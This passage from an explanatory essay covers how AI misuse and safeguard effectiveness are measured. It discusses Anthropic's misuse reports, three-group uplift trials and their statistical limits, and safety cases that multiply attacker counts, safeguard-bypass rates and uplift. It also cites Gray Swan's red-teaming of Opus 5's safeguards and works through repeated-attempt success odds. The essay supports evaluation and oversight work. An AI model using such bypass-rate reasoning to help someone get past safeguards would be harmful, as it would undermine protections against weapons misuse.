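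The September report has the same limitation. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Only one case, which involved distillation, concerned Fable or the Mythos models. Those models' strong safeguards could explain this, but so could other factors. The report covers activity disrupted from December to August, and Fable 5 was continuously available only from July. Fable also passes flagged requests to an Opus model, so some of the misuse recorded on Opus may have begun as a request to Fable.

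The report shows that misuse happens and that Anthropic has stopped some of it. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* goes further, concluding that the risks remain manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards and detection. That may be true, but detected cases can't establish it without some estimate of the undetected ones.

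In one exercise in the report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search could become a useful measurement if Anthropic repeated it every few months with the same method and published the results, because outsiders could then at least follow the trend.

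### Uplift trials

None of these methods shows how much difference the model's help makes. Anthropic's investigators try to judge this in each case by asking how much AI increased the attack's speed, scale and depth, but they can't observe the same attacker working without AI. In an uplift trial, researchers can compare results with and without the model because they randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without it.

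A trial of a safeguard needs three groups. The first uses only ordinary tools such as a search engine, the second also has the model with its safeguards on, and the third has the ordinary tools and the model with its safeguards off. Suppose 10%, 12% and 30% of the participants complete the task, respectively. The model raises the completion rate by 20 percentage points without safeguards and by only 2 with them, so the safeguards appear to remove 90% of the uplift.

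But with 100 people in each group, the uncertainty on that 2-point difference would be about 9 points in either direction. The protected model's true uplift could be anywhere from zero to more than half that of the unprotected model. Large trials are expensive, especially when the task takes weeks, which limits how certain a developer can be.

The task also has to be safe. In computer security, participants can attack a sealed copy of a network. In biology, they can work with a harmless organism that requires similar laboratory skills, but researchers then have to argue that success with it predicts success with a dangerous one. Participants may be less determined than real attackers, and they usually can't spend months trying to get past the safeguards. A trial like this is therefore better evidence about a novice with limited time than about a state laboratory.

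### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For misuse, it has to connect the results of safeguard tests to an estimate of harm in the world. A very simple version multiplies three numbers:

added incidents per year = serious attackers × chance of getting past the safeguards × increase in their chance of success

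If 50 serious attackers try each year, 10% get past the safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success by 4 percentage points, the model adds an average of 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years. The developer would then have to argue that this risk is acceptable. That depends on how much harm an incident would do, which could range from a stolen customer list to an epidemic.

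The first number comes from threat intelligence, the second from red-teaming, and the third from an uplift trial. All three are uncertain, and their errors multiply. If each could be three times too high or too low, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

The second number is especially easy to underestimate. Gray Swan's 150 failed attempts on each task against Opus 5's safeguards don't rule out a 2% success rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times at that rate would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A safety case should therefore use the chance that a person eventually gets through, given how soon the company would notice and ban them.

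Anthropic has published a risk report that follows this kind of argument for chemical and biological weapons. It begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how, and then covers what the relevant models can do and how the company reduces the risk. The measures include real-time classifiers, later monitoring, access controls, bounties and protection of the model's weights. The report ends its discussion of safeguards with an overall assessment of the risk. This is more useful than a list of test scores because readers can see which step they disagree with. But the argument is still a prediction about misuse, and it comes from the company that wants to release the model.

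Measurements after release can show that such a prediction was wrong. If the argument assumes 50 serious attackers a year and the developer finds 60 in the first month, the estimate needs revising even if no one has reported harm. Finding only two would be much weaker evidence that the estimate was too high, because the developer may have missed the rest. Before release, the developer should write down which findings would make it tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.
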